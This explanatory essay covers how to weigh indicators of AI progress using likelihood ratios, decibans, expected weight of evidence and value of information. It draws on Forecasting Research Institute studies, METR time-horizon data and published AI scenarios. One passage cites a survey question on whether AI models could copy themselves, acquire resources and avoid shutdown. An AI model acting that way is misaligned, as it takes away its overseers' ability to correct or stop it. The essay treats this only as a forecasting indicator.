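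A forecaster would learn more from whether models are catching up on messy tasks than from how good they are today. Wiblin knew of no test that could settle whether they are, because messy and well-defined tasks have no common scale. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) has since compared benchmark extrapolations with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolations give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. This favours the slow path, although some of the gap may come from errors in the extrapolations.

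The success of agents is the clearest evidence for the fast path. By Wiblin's account, tens of thousands of programmers found in December 2025 that they could leave significant projects to an agent, and agents then spread to millions of other users. On the slow path, agents should have kept disappointing people. But Wiblin had seen no progress on continual learning, the ability to go on learning after training, which Newman suspected the fast path would need. More data and computing power seem to have been enough to make agents useful without it. The lack of progress on continual learning is evidence for the slow path if Newman's suspicion was right. Otherwise it counts for little, because it was never improbable on the fast path.

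Newman thought the most important indicator was how much AI speeds up AI research, but doubted that outsiders would be able to see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on inside access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Newman's slow scenario also contains a factor of two, but the match is not evidence for that scenario, because his figure is for how much AI speeds up researchers' work and METR's is for the progress that results.

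### Scenarios that nobody listed

A reading that fits both of Newman's scenarios can still count against a scenario he left out. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

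Suppose that in January 2025 a forecaster gave 45% to each of Newman's two scenarios, fast and slow, and 10% to a third in which AI stays poor at original mathematics for decades. Suppose also that AI had a 30% chance of solving so many problems by late 2026 in either of Newman's scenarios, and a 1% chance in the third. After AI solves them, the odds between fast and slow stay even, so a forecaster who had listed only those two would record a weight of zero. But the forecaster who included the third scenario lowers its probability from 10% to 0.4%, which is a large change of mind about what AI can do.

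Forecasters can guard against this by setting aside some probability for "none of the above". To update that probability, they have to judge how likely the reading would be under a scenario nobody has described.

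## How can an indicator be valued before it is read?

Following an indicator takes time, so forecasters have to choose which ones to follow before they know the readings. They should compare indicators by what they could learn from every possible reading, not only by the likelihood ratio of the most dramatic one, which may never occur.

Suppose scenario A is true. Each possible reading then occurs with its likelihood under A, and each supplies some weight of evidence for A over a rival, B. The expected weight of evidence is the average of these weights, with each one multiplied by the probability of its reading:

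expected weight = P(E₁ | A) × log [P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | B)] + … + P(Eₙ | A) × log [P(Eₙ | A) / P(Eₙ | B)]

Statisticians call this sum the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of likelihoods. It is zero if A and B give every reading the same probability, and positive otherwise.

Compare a rare event that would nearly settle the matter with a common one that would only nudge it (weights in decibans):

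| | Rare event | Common event |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under A | 2% | 70% |
| Likelihood under B | 0.02% | 40% |
| Weight for A if it happens | +20.0 | +2.4 |
| Weight for A if it doesn't | −0.09 | −3.0 |
| Expected weight for A if A is true | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Expected weight for B if B is true | 0.08 | 0.8 |

Even if A is true, there is a 98% chance that the rare event won't happen and the forecaster will learn almost nothing. To give as much evidence on average as the common event, the rare event would have to be more than 25,000 times as likely under A as under B. Both events give more evidence on average than the data-centre spending in the earlier example, which supplies an average of 0.07 decibans for take-off over slowdown if a take-off is true.

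This argument is about where to direct effort. A forecaster doesn't need to monitor for a disaster that would be widely reported anyway.

### Turing's theorems

Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* credits Turing with two theorems about these averages. One is that the expected likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis is exactly 1. The proof assumes that B is true and gives every reading a nonzero probability. Reading Eᵢ then has probability P(Eᵢ | B), and its ratio in favour of A is P(Eᵢ | A) / P(Eᵢ | B). Their product is P(Eᵢ | A), which sums to 1 over all the readings. For the common event, the sum is 0.4 × 1.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.

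The average ratio isn't below 1 when the hypothesis is false, because a false hypothesis usually loses a little and occasionally gains a lot. If B is true, the rare event has a 1 in 5,000 chance of multiplying the odds of A by 100, and this exactly balances the small loss in every other case. Since the average can't exceed 1, a false hypothesis has at most a 1 in 10 chance of a ratio of 10 or more in its favour, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of a ratio of 100 or more.

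Turing's other theorem is that the expected weight of evidence for the truth is never negative, and is zero only if the indicator is irrelevant. This follows from the first result, that the average ratio for the false hypothesis is 1. The average of the logarithms of some numbers is never more than the logarithm of their average, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the expected weight for the false hypothesis is at most zero. The weights for the true hypothesis are the same numbers with the signs reversed, so their average is at least zero. Good concludes that looking at new evidence can never be wrong in expectation, provided we ignore the money and effort it takes to look.

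Both theorems assume that one of the two hypotheses is true and that the forecaster has the likelihoods right. If the likelihoods are badly wrong, an indicator can be worse than no indicator. Suppose A is true, but the common event has a 50% chance under A, not the 70% the forecaster assumed. Half the time the forecaster adds 2.4 decibans for A, and the other half they subtract 3.0, so on average they move slightly away from the truth.

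Correct likelihoods can also mislead. Turing pointed out that one can estimate in advance how many trials it would take to reach a given weight of evidence. Ten events like the common one would supply 8 decibans on average, if they were conditionally independent. But even if A is true, there is a 15% chance that five or fewer of the ten would happen, and the total would then favour B. Good's rule of thumb for evidence that arrives in many small pieces is that the standard deviation of the total, in decibans, is about three times the square root of its expected value. By this rule, an expected total of 8 decibans has a standard deviation of about 8.

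### Where to set the threshold

Many indicators are numbers, and people turn them into yes-or-no questions by choosing a threshold. In the running example, the question was whether METR's time horizon at 80% success would reach 40 hours by the end of 2027. The forecaster could have chosen 10 hours or 160 (the likelihoods are again invented):

| Threshold | Likelihood under fast progress | Likelihood under slow progress | Weight for fast if reached | Weight for fast if missed | Expected weight for fast if fast is true | Expected weight for slow if slow is true |
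|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 95% | 60% | +2.0 | −9.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 40 hours | 60% | 15% | +6.0 | −3.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 160 hours | 20% | 2% | +10.0 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Reaching 160 hours would be the strongest evidence for fast progress, but this threshold has the lowest expected weight whichever scenario is true. Someone who says they will take fast progress seriously only when AI does something astonishing has chosen a high threshold like this one. The best choice depends on which scenario the forecaster is more worried about missing. The 40-hour threshold has the highest expected weight if progress is fast, and the 10-hour threshold has the highest if progress is slow, because a failure to reach even 10 hours would be hard to reconcile with fast progress.

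Recording the number itself is better still. If the forecaster sorts the result into four bands (under 10 hours, 10 to 40, 40 to 160, and 160 or more), the same likelihoods give an expected weight of 3.1 decibans if progress is fast and 3.3 if it is slow. Both figures are higher than any single threshold gives. But the forecaster then has to estimate a likelihood for every band, and may get some of them wrong.

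### Value of information

Forecasters often start from a question they care about, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and look for nearer questions whose answers would change their forecast. Call the distant question U and the nearer one C. The value of information, or VOI, is how much the forecaster expects the answer to C to change their forecast of U:

VOI = P(C) × D[P(U | C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U | not C), P(U)]

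Here D[a, b] = a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log[(1 − a)/(1 − b)] is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time between the new forecast and the old one. The result is the mutual information between U and C.

Unlike expected weight, VOI depends on the prior. Suppose two forecasters agree on the likelihoods of the 40-hour milestone, but one gives fast progress a prior of 25% and the other 1%. The VOI is 17 times as large for the first forecaster, because the second is already nearly certain that progress will not be fast.

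To compare forecasters with different priors, researchers divide VOI by its maximum, which is the VOI of a question that would settle U completely. This maximum is the entropy of U, −P(U) × log P(U) − [1 − P(U)] × log[1 − P(U)]. The milestone's VOI is 16% of the maximum for the forecaster whose prior is 25%, and 9% for the one whose prior is 1%. The percentage still depends on the prior, but much less than VOI does.

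Anyone who has a forecaster's P(U), P(C) and P(U | C) can work back to the likelihoods:

P(C | U) = P(U | C) × P(C) / P(U)

P(C | not U) = [1 − P(U | C)] × P(C) / [1 − P(U)]

For example, a forecaster might give U a 10% chance, C a 20% chance, and U a 30% chance if C happens. C is then 60% likely if U is true and about 16% likely if U is false, a likelihood ratio of 3.9. The calculation can also reveal inconsistent forecasts. If P(U | C) × P(C) is larger than P(U), the likelihood of C if U is true exceeds 100%, so the three answers cannot all be right.

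### Interviewing experts for better questions

The Forecasting Research Institute has used VOI in two studies of the risk from AI. For one, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. The distant question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In about an hour, each person named events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their answer. The team turned these into 75 forecasting questions and adjusted thresholds or dropped conditions where a question seemed almost certain to resolve one way.

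Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. They later gave more careful forecasts on 13 of them, and on ten of the most popular AI questions from the public forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as those from the platforms (p = .025, meaning that a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance). Among later questions the advantage was elevenfold, but it was not statistically significant (p = .10). These are some of the scores:

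| Question | Source | Average percentage of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts think the world's response has not reduced the risk | Interview | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Interview | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interview | 1.68% |
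| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence | Platform | 0.28% |
| AI passes a particular version of the Turing test before 2030 | Platform | 0.27% |
| AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year on its own by 2030 | Interview | 0.02% |

Each of the top two scores depends heavily on one rater. For the 2030 question about people being shut out, one rater gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. These answers give a VOI of 25% of the maximum for this rater, and without them the average falls from 3.55% to about 0.5%. They also imply a likelihood ratio of about 110, and a 50% chance that the event will happen by 2030 if AI is going to cause extinction by 2100. The rater may believe that, but probably few people would give such a figure if asked for it directly.

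The ninefold advantage also comes from a lopsided comparison. The team chose most of the 13 interview questions because they had done well in an earlier round, which used the same eight superforecasters. It chose the platform questions for their popularity, and platforms don't set out to maximise VOI. The result therefore suggests that interviews followed by a filter can find better indicators than selecting by popularity, but it is weaker evidence of how good a typical interview question is. McCaslin and colleagues found no significant differences between individual questions, and advise against putting much weight on the rankings.

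The eight raters were also sceptical about the risk, giving extinction an average probability of 0.25%. The team put some of the questions to 11 experts who were more worried, and their highest-scoring question was whether the world would still have no aligned general AI by 2070. It scored 14.7% of the maximum with the experts but 0.4% with the superforecasters. For the experts, questions about 2050 to 2070 averaged 5.9%, while questions about 2030 averaged only 0.6%. These experts expected to learn much less from early indicators, even though early indicators leave more time to act.

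The team noticed that interviewees kept proposing dramatic, unlikely events instead of duller, more likely ones, and suspected that its own interview technique had encouraged this. Such events can have a huge likelihood ratio and still be poor indicators, as the rare event in the first table shows.

### How much of the dispute could the 2030 indicators explain?

In April and May 2023, the institute's other study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), paired 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, with 11 people who were concerned about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a near-permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100. The sceptics' median probability of such a catastrophe rose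 from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR, or a group like it, would find by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. For the median pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

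That pair, called Blake and Yael in the study, show why the figure is so small. Blake put the risk at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%. If METR made the finding, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, which implies likelihood ratios of 1.1 and 1.5, or 0.4 and 1.7 decibans. Their prior odds are almost 22 decibans apart, so even with Yael's ratio, Blake would have moved only a small part of the way to Yael's prior. The finding would also widen their disagreement in percentage points. The expected narrowing comes from the case where METR finds nothing and Yael drops to 19.4%.

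Each forecaster expects their own probability to stay the same on average, a principle called conservation of expected evidence. So if two people agree on how likely an event is, they cannot expect that learning whether it happened will bring them closer together. Blake and Yael can expect to move closer because he gave the finding a 15% chance, she gave it 31.5%, and the researchers used a figure in between. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that if a single question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

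Some questions did matter a good deal to individuals. For the median concerned participant, the best of the 2030 questions was worth 5.3% of the maximum VOI, and for the median sceptic 9.5%. The most valuable question for the concerned group was whether well-known alignment researchers would become less worried, which was worth 2.4% of the maximum to its median member and nothing to the median sceptic. For the sceptics, it was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

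Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. They included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030, whether AI would write published review articles and top-ten apps by itself, and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release. The question of whether AI would solve novel maths problems had little more value, at 0.3% for the concerned group and zero for the sceptics. The median forecasts of this happening by 2030 were 10% and 20% respectively. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems, so an event can surprise forecasters and still be a poor indicator of the risk they were debating.

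The study also listed "red flags", events that participants thought unlikely but would find very alarming. If AI killed people in two incidents with a rising death toll, the median sceptic's probability of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. Sceptics gave such incidents about a 0.25% chance by 2030, so the indicator's value to the median sceptic was only 0.01% of the maximum.

People can disagree about what an answer would mean even when the question has a high VOI. For the concerned group, the question of whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 had a VOI of 8.9% of the maximum, higher than any of the 2030 questions. Yet across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while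 others thought it would show that people could control powerful AI well enough to profit from it.

The conditional forecasts behind all these figures were shaky. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about rising death tolls, their median probability of catastrophe if that happened was 37%, but when they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, below where they started. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that people didn't always update as they had predicted. Concerned participants often expected new policies to have little effect on their forecasts, but three lowered theirs during the project because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

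Several indicators together might explain more than any one of them, but this study didn't cover combinations. McCaslin and colleagues asked about them in a later survey of seven superforecasters. If four of the most informative events all happened, the group's probability of extinction would rise almost elevenfold, and if none did, it would fall to about a third of its current level. Most of the questions in *Roots of Disagreement* resolve in 2030, so the institute can't check until then whether the participants change their minds as they predicted.

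### Could AI find and rate the indicators?

Both studies took a lot of people's time. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a later essay that builds on the institute's work, describes a small test of a less labor-intensive method at a forecasting conference in 2023. Half the people in a room wrote questions that would help predict a distant outcome, such as the share of married couples in 2050 who will be of the same sex. The other half rated these questions, along with some from a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the purpose, without knowing which came from the model. On average, they rated the model's questions as more informative. Models have improved greatly since then, so they can very likely now write good candidate questions with little human effort.

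Rating candidate indicators requires good forecasts, and forecasting is a separate skill. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still outperformed individual AI systems on one current leaderboard. *The near term potential of AI forecasting for public* argues that the most valuable questions tend to be hard and need something closer to a research project than a few hours of forecasting. If so, quick ratings will be least reliable for the most important indicators.

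The essay on conditional forecasting also disagrees with the institute about how to treat contradictory answers. In its example, an expert first gives U a 10% chance, but their answers about a related event imply 13%. The institute asked people to revise such answers until they were consistent. The essay counts the change from 10% to 13% as a sign that the related event was worth thinking about. That is reasonable for someone exploring their own views, but it mixes what the forecaster learned by thinking with what they would learn from reading the indicator.

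### When is an indicator worth money?

Economists use "value of information" differently, to mean how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the person making it knew the answer first. An answer that couldn't change the decision has no value in this sense, even if it would greatly change a forecast.

Consider the 40-hour milestone again. Suppose that preparing for fast progress that never comes costs an organisation $1 million, and that being caught unprepared costs either $1 million or $10 million:

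| Prior probability of fast progress | Cost of being unprepared | Percentage of maximum VOI | Value of knowing whether the milestone is reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1 million | 16% | $37,500 |
| 25% | $10 million | 16% | $0 |
| 10% | $10 million | 14% | $365,000 |

When being unprepared costs $10 million, the organisation should again prepare if its probability is above about 9%. With a prior of 25%, its probability would stay above that level even after a missed milestone, so it would prepare either way and the answer is worth nothing. With a prior of 10%, it should also prepare for now, but a missed milestone would lower its probability to 5%, and it could then save the cost of preparing. The answer is most valuable at this prior, although it is slightly less informative by the institute's measure.

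These figures apply only if the organisation can wait for the answer and still act in time. If preparation takes two years and must begin now, the answer has no value in any of the three cases.

Stakes can also reverse the ranking of the rare and common events from the start of this section. Suppose A is fast progress, an organisation gives it only a 1% chance, and the costs are still $1 million and $10 million. The common event would raise the probability of A to 1.7%, which is too low to change the organisation's decision, so watching for it is worth nothing. The rare event would raise the probability to about 50%, and the organisation would prepare. Watching for the rare event is worth only about $1,800 because it is so unlikely. People who are far from changing course need stronger evidence than a modest indicator can supply alone.

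A government also can't tell from a high VOI which events to bring about. Most participants in *Roots of Disagreement* seem to have answered as if they had just heard that an event had happened and asked what else must be true. News that the US had passed strict AI laws might make them more worried, even if the laws reduced the danger, because dangerous incidents might have prompted the laws. To judge the effect of the laws, a forecaster has to compare worlds that are alike except for the laws. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists conditional forecasts about policy as part of the institute's current work, and these are useful to a government only if the forecasters estimate what the policy itself would cause.

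## How can likelihoods be estimated when scenarios are loosely described?

Most of the likelihoods so far were invented for an example or taken from a forecaster's answers. People who work with published scenarios have to infer likelihoods from the text, and few authors write scenarios with that use in mind. The Government Office for Science argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve the deep uncertainty that scenarios are meant to address. But it also wants policymakers to monitor which future is arriving, and they can't do that without some idea of how probable an indicator reading would be in each scenario.

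### What one scenario text implies

In the Slow Burn scenario, progress slows only after 2028, so AI could still reach METR's 40-hour milestone by the end of 2027. The earlier example gave the milestone a likelihood of 15% under slow progress. A forecaster who used that figure for Slow Burn would count the milestone as evidence against a scenario that allows it. The likelihood under Take-Off is also unclear, because the office gives no date for when automated research starts to speed up progress. As described, all the scenarios could look much the same in 2027.

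The scenarios are more definite about 2030, but even the "days" of software work that AI can do on the slow path could mean two or ten, and the office doesn't give a success rate. It reports that METR's figure at about 50% success was already 12 hours, or a day and a half of work, in February 2026. It also warns that METR's data don't directly measure messier work, and that its own scenarios don't extrapolate from any single benchmark. A forecaster therefore has to make the scenario more specific, then judge what METR would measure if that version were true.

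### Averaging over versions

A composite scenario covers several more specific versions. Suppose two forecasters think a take-off could come about in three ways, which differ in what happens in 2027. They agree on how probable the 40-hour milestone is in each version, but not on how probable the versions are (all the numbers are invented):

| Version of take-off | Likelihood of the milestone | Weight, first forecaster | Weight, second forecaster |
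|---|---|---|---|
| AI is already speeding up research in 2027 | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Progress stays on trend until 2028, then accelerates | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Progress stalls in 2027, and a later breakthrough restarts it | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Take-off as a whole | | 62% | 38% |

Each weight is the probability of a version on the assumption that a take-off is coming. To get the likelihood for take-off as a whole, a forecaster multiplies each version's likelihood by its weight and adds up the results:

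P(E | S) = P(V₁ | S) × P(E | V₁) + … + P(Vₙ | S) × P(E | Vₙ)

The first forecaster's likelihood is 0.5 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 62%. The second forecaster thinks a late breakthrough is the most likely route and gets 38%.

Suppose the milestone has a 40% chance if progress merely continues. The likelihood ratio of take-off to continued progress is then 1.55 for the first forecaster and 0.95 for the second. The first treats the milestone as weak evidence for a take-off and the second treats it as very weak evidence against one, even though they disagree only about what a take-off would look like.

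Good describes a theorem that when a scenario has several versions, its likelihood ratio is the weighted average of the versions' ratios. Turing had noticed a special case during the war. The versions' ratios here are 2.25, 1.25 and 0.25, so the ratio for take-off must lie between 0.25 and 2.25 whatever the weights. The two forecasters can therefore see before they start arguing that the milestone is worth at most 3.5 decibans for take-off and at most 6 against it.

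The weights are themselves prior probabilities. People with different priors can easily agree on a likelihood ratio only if their scenarios are precise, because with loose scenarios they also have to agree on how probable each version is.

Weights change as readings come in. If the milestone arrives, the first forecaster should raise the weight of early acceleration within take-off from 50% to 73%, and cut the weight of the late breakthrough from 20% to 3%. The forecaster has to use these new weights to calculate the likelihood of the next reading.

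### Scenarios that fit any reading

Some published scenarios deliberately include contradictory versions. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five futures. In one, "The Plateau", a company called FrontierAI tries scaling one last time in early 2027, with a training run that uses five times more computing power than any public model. The scenario then has two possible endings. In one, the new system is only slightly better and AI shares crash. In the other, it works reliably over longer periods and excitement about AI returns.

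Someone could therefore cite The Plateau as a correct prediction after either result, but giving it full credit both times would mean treating both likelihoods as 100%. The likelihoods of all possible results under one scenario must add up to 100%, so if the two endings are equally probable, each result has a 50% chance. Suppose that under a rival scenario such a run has an 80% chance of succeeding. A disappointing run then favours The Plateau with a likelihood ratio of 50/20, or 2.5, and a successful run counts against it with a ratio of 50/80, or about 0.63.

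Özcan and colleagues don't say how probable each ending is, but a basic assumption of their scenario is that AI capabilities "hit a hard ceiling", which fits the disappointing run much better than the successful one. A reader who gave the disappointing ending 80% would get a ratio of 4 from a disappointment and 0.25 from a success. Giving one ending a high probability means the scenario gains more support if that ending happens and loses more if it doesn't.

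Likelihoods can be estimated even for a scenario vague enough to allow every outcome. If a benchmark score could fall into any of four bands and the scenario allows all four, then without further detail each band gets a likelihood of 25%. If the score lands in a band that had a 70% chance under a rival scenario, the likelihood ratio is 2.8 to 1 in the rival's favor. If the rival is just as vague, the ratio is 1, and the score favors neither scenario.

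Other parts of The Plateau are specific enough to be proved wrong. In that scenario, progress has flattened by late 2026 and a shortage of investment keeps companies from training larger models. METR's estimate that capabilities have recently been advancing about twice as fast as before is strong evidence against it.

### From a text to a number

A forecaster can begin by listing versions of each scenario, including one for routes nobody has thought of. The versions only need to differ in ways that affect the indicator. Take-Off has pages about trade, jobs and military rivalry, but most of this doesn't affect what METR will measure in 2027.

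The next step is to suppose each version true and work out what would follow. In *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, Max H says the forecaster should understand the mechanism well enough to deduce what else would be true in the imagined world and how further events would change it. Max H compares this with an "ideological Turing test", in which someone tries to state an opponent's view well enough to pass as a supporter. Reasoning this way within another person's model of how AI will develop is probably harder than passing that test, and Max H thinks that even people who proposed the main competing models often can't do it. For the 40-hour milestone, a forecaster might ask what the leading companies would be doing in early 2027 if their research were already accelerating, and what could still keep the time horizon below 40 hours.

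People who believe in a scenario can often fill in details that its published description leaves out. Experts supplied candidate indicators in this way for the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees. The supporters of each scenario can also supply the likelihoods for their side of the ratio, but they have a motive to call every likely event a prediction of theirs. It helps to ask them, before anyone knows the result, for the likelihood of every possible reading of an indicator, since these have to add up to 100%.

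Forecasters can check these judgements against a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to the present one to serve as a guide. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to explain their growth forecasts. Many reasoned from electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. That record is a good guide to the likelihood of fast growth in a scenario where AI resembles earlier technologies, but a weaker one in a take-off scenario, because no earlier technology could do the work of adapting businesses to itself.

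Reference classes can also give conflicting estimates, even when they come from a single document. The Government Office for Science cites research in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. It also gives METR's figures at 50% success, which rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. If METR's May 2026 figure of about 3 hours at 80% success grew at the slower rate, it would reach about 21 hours by the end of 2027. At the faster rate, it would reach roughly 250 hours. The 40-hour milestone lies between the two, so its likelihood under "continued progress" depends heavily on which trend the phrase refers to.

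It is sometimes easier to judge the ratio directly than to estimate two likelihoods. If a senior researcher leaves a leading company and warns that its systems are improving themselves, nobody can say whether the chance of that exact event was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. A forecaster may still feel able to say that it was three times as probable under a take-off as without one. Good believed that people can sense weights of evidence directly, and hoped that using decibans would eventually improve the judgement of doctors and lawyers. However, nobody can check whether a ratio judged without estimating the likelihoods is consistent with the likelihoods of other readings. Max H suggests practising on prediction markets by working out what ratio a price jump implies. For example, if news moves a price from 20% to 33%, the odds go from 1:4 to about 1:2, so traders have treated the news as having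 a ratio of about 2.

Whatever their method, forecasters should write down their likelihoods before they see the indicator's reading. They should also record in advance the versions of the scenario they considered, the weight they gave each, and a rule for deciding what counts. For METR's time horizon, the rule has to cover the success rate, the deadline, and whether unreleased models count. Otherwise, forecasters can easily persuade themselves afterwards that they had always meant the version that best fit the result.

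### Forecasts made within scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected expert forecasts in a form that comes close to this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEAP, a three-year panel that regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, people who work at AI companies and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI capability at the end of 2030 in fairly concrete terms. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all those that would take five days, and in the rapid scenario it surpasses all freelance software engineers. A capability counts only if AI is about as cheap and reliable as a human professional.

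Karger and colleagues used much the same scenarios in a separate survey from October 2025 to February 2026. They asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the US economy within each scenario and overall. The median economist expected growth of 3.3% a year in 2025–2029 if progress was rapid, and 2.5% overall. The researchers checked each person's answers for consistency and invited people to revise any that were inconsistent.

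Forecasts of this kind contain likelihoods. Pooling the economists' answers gives about a 10% chance, overall, that growth in 2025–2029 will average more than 4.6%. If progress is rapid, the chance is roughly 30% (an interpolation between the figures they gave). Economists put the probability of rapid progress at 14%. The overall chance is a weighted average of the chances with and without rapid progress, so if x is the chance without it,

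10% = 0.14 × 30% + 0.86 × x

which makes x about 6.7%. Growth above 4.6% would therefore favour rapid progress over the other two scenarios by a ratio of about 4.5. That is a respectable indicator, but a slow one. The last of the growth figures will arrive in 2030, when experts can look at AI itself to see which scenario came true.

The same method would work for earlier indicators. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel about METR's time horizon and about when a rapid scenario would arrive. If panelists forecast the time horizon twice, first assuming that a rapid scenario would arrive by 2030 and then assuming that it would not, their answers would provide the likelihoods that were made up for the 40-hour example.

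The economists' survey also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. That means they disagreed more about the likelihoods than about the priors, so forecasters who differ only in their priors, like the three in the first worked example, may be unusual. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all their questions, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. One expert's likelihood, even with an honest range around it, can therefore miss a large part of the uncertainty.

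The essay *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* argues that LEAP's slow scenario is too ambitious to be the lowest option, since it includes household robots that make coffee and songs as good as a major label's. A member of the research team replied that panelists choose the scenario that best matches reality, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. That is a reasonable defence of the survey, but it means "slow" covers everything from stagnation to substantial progress. Suppose AI can handle half of those eight-hour jobs by the end of 2027. This is quite likely under the slow scenario as written, which requires it by 2030, and very unlikely if progress stopped in 2025. A forecaster who wants a likelihood for "slow" has to decide how much weight to give each possibility.

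The same essay cites an earlier survey by the institute in which answers depended heavily on the format of the question. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X", next to examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The researcher replied that this is a particular problem with very low probabilities. It affects likelihood ratios unusually strongly, because a low likelihood in the denominator can make the ratio almost any size.

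### Ranges, thresholds and words

Since the numbers are uncertain, a forecaster should find out whether the conclusion survives reasonable changes to them. The simplest check is to give each likelihood a range and calculate the lowest and highest ratios. Here are two comparisons from earlier, with invented ranges:

| Reading | Likelihood under take-off | Likelihood under the rival | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
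|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-hour milestone by the end of 2027 (rival: continued progress) | 38–62% | 30–50% | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Month-long software projects in 2030 (rival: slowdown) | 85–99% | 2–15% | 5.7 | 50 |

The 40-hour milestone could favour either scenario, so it would be better to record it as roughly neutral than to argue over a ratio of 1.2. The month-long projects favour take-off over slowdown across the whole range of estimates, although the ratio could be as low as 6 or as high as 50. These extremes overstate the uncertainty somewhat, because reaching either one requires one likelihood to be at the top of its range and the other at the bottom.

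Nearly all of the uncertainty about the month-long projects comes from the smaller likelihood. Lowering the likelihood under take-off from 95% to 85% removes half a deciban of evidence, while raising the likelihood under slowdown from 5% to 15% removes almost five. When a reading seems to be strong evidence, forecasters should therefore spend most of their time working out how it could have happened under the scenario it counts against.

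A forecaster can also work backwards from a decision to the likelihood ratio it requires. The organisation that gave fast progress a 25% chance and would start preparing at 50% needs a ratio of at least 3. If the milestone has a 60% chance under fast progress, the organisation should prepare when it sees the milestone as long as the chance under slow progress is at most 20%. Staff who disagree about whether that chance is 8% or 15% can still agree to prepare.

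Many people prefer words to numbers, and several verbal scales exist for likelihood ratios. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed one for scientific hypotheses, Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery later revised it, and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes published another for courts. They use similar words for very different ratios:

| Likelihood ratio | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery | European forensic scale |
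|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Substantial | Positive | Weak |
| 19 | Strong | Positive | Moderate |
| 200 | Decisive | Very strong | Moderately strong |

The forensic scale has to cover DNA evidence, where likelihood ratios can reach the millions. Ratios for AI indicators are rarely close to that large. An analyst who calls the month-long projects "strong evidence" should therefore also give the ratio, or readers used to another scale will misjudge how strong the evidence is.

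### Should a ratio carry its own uncertainty?

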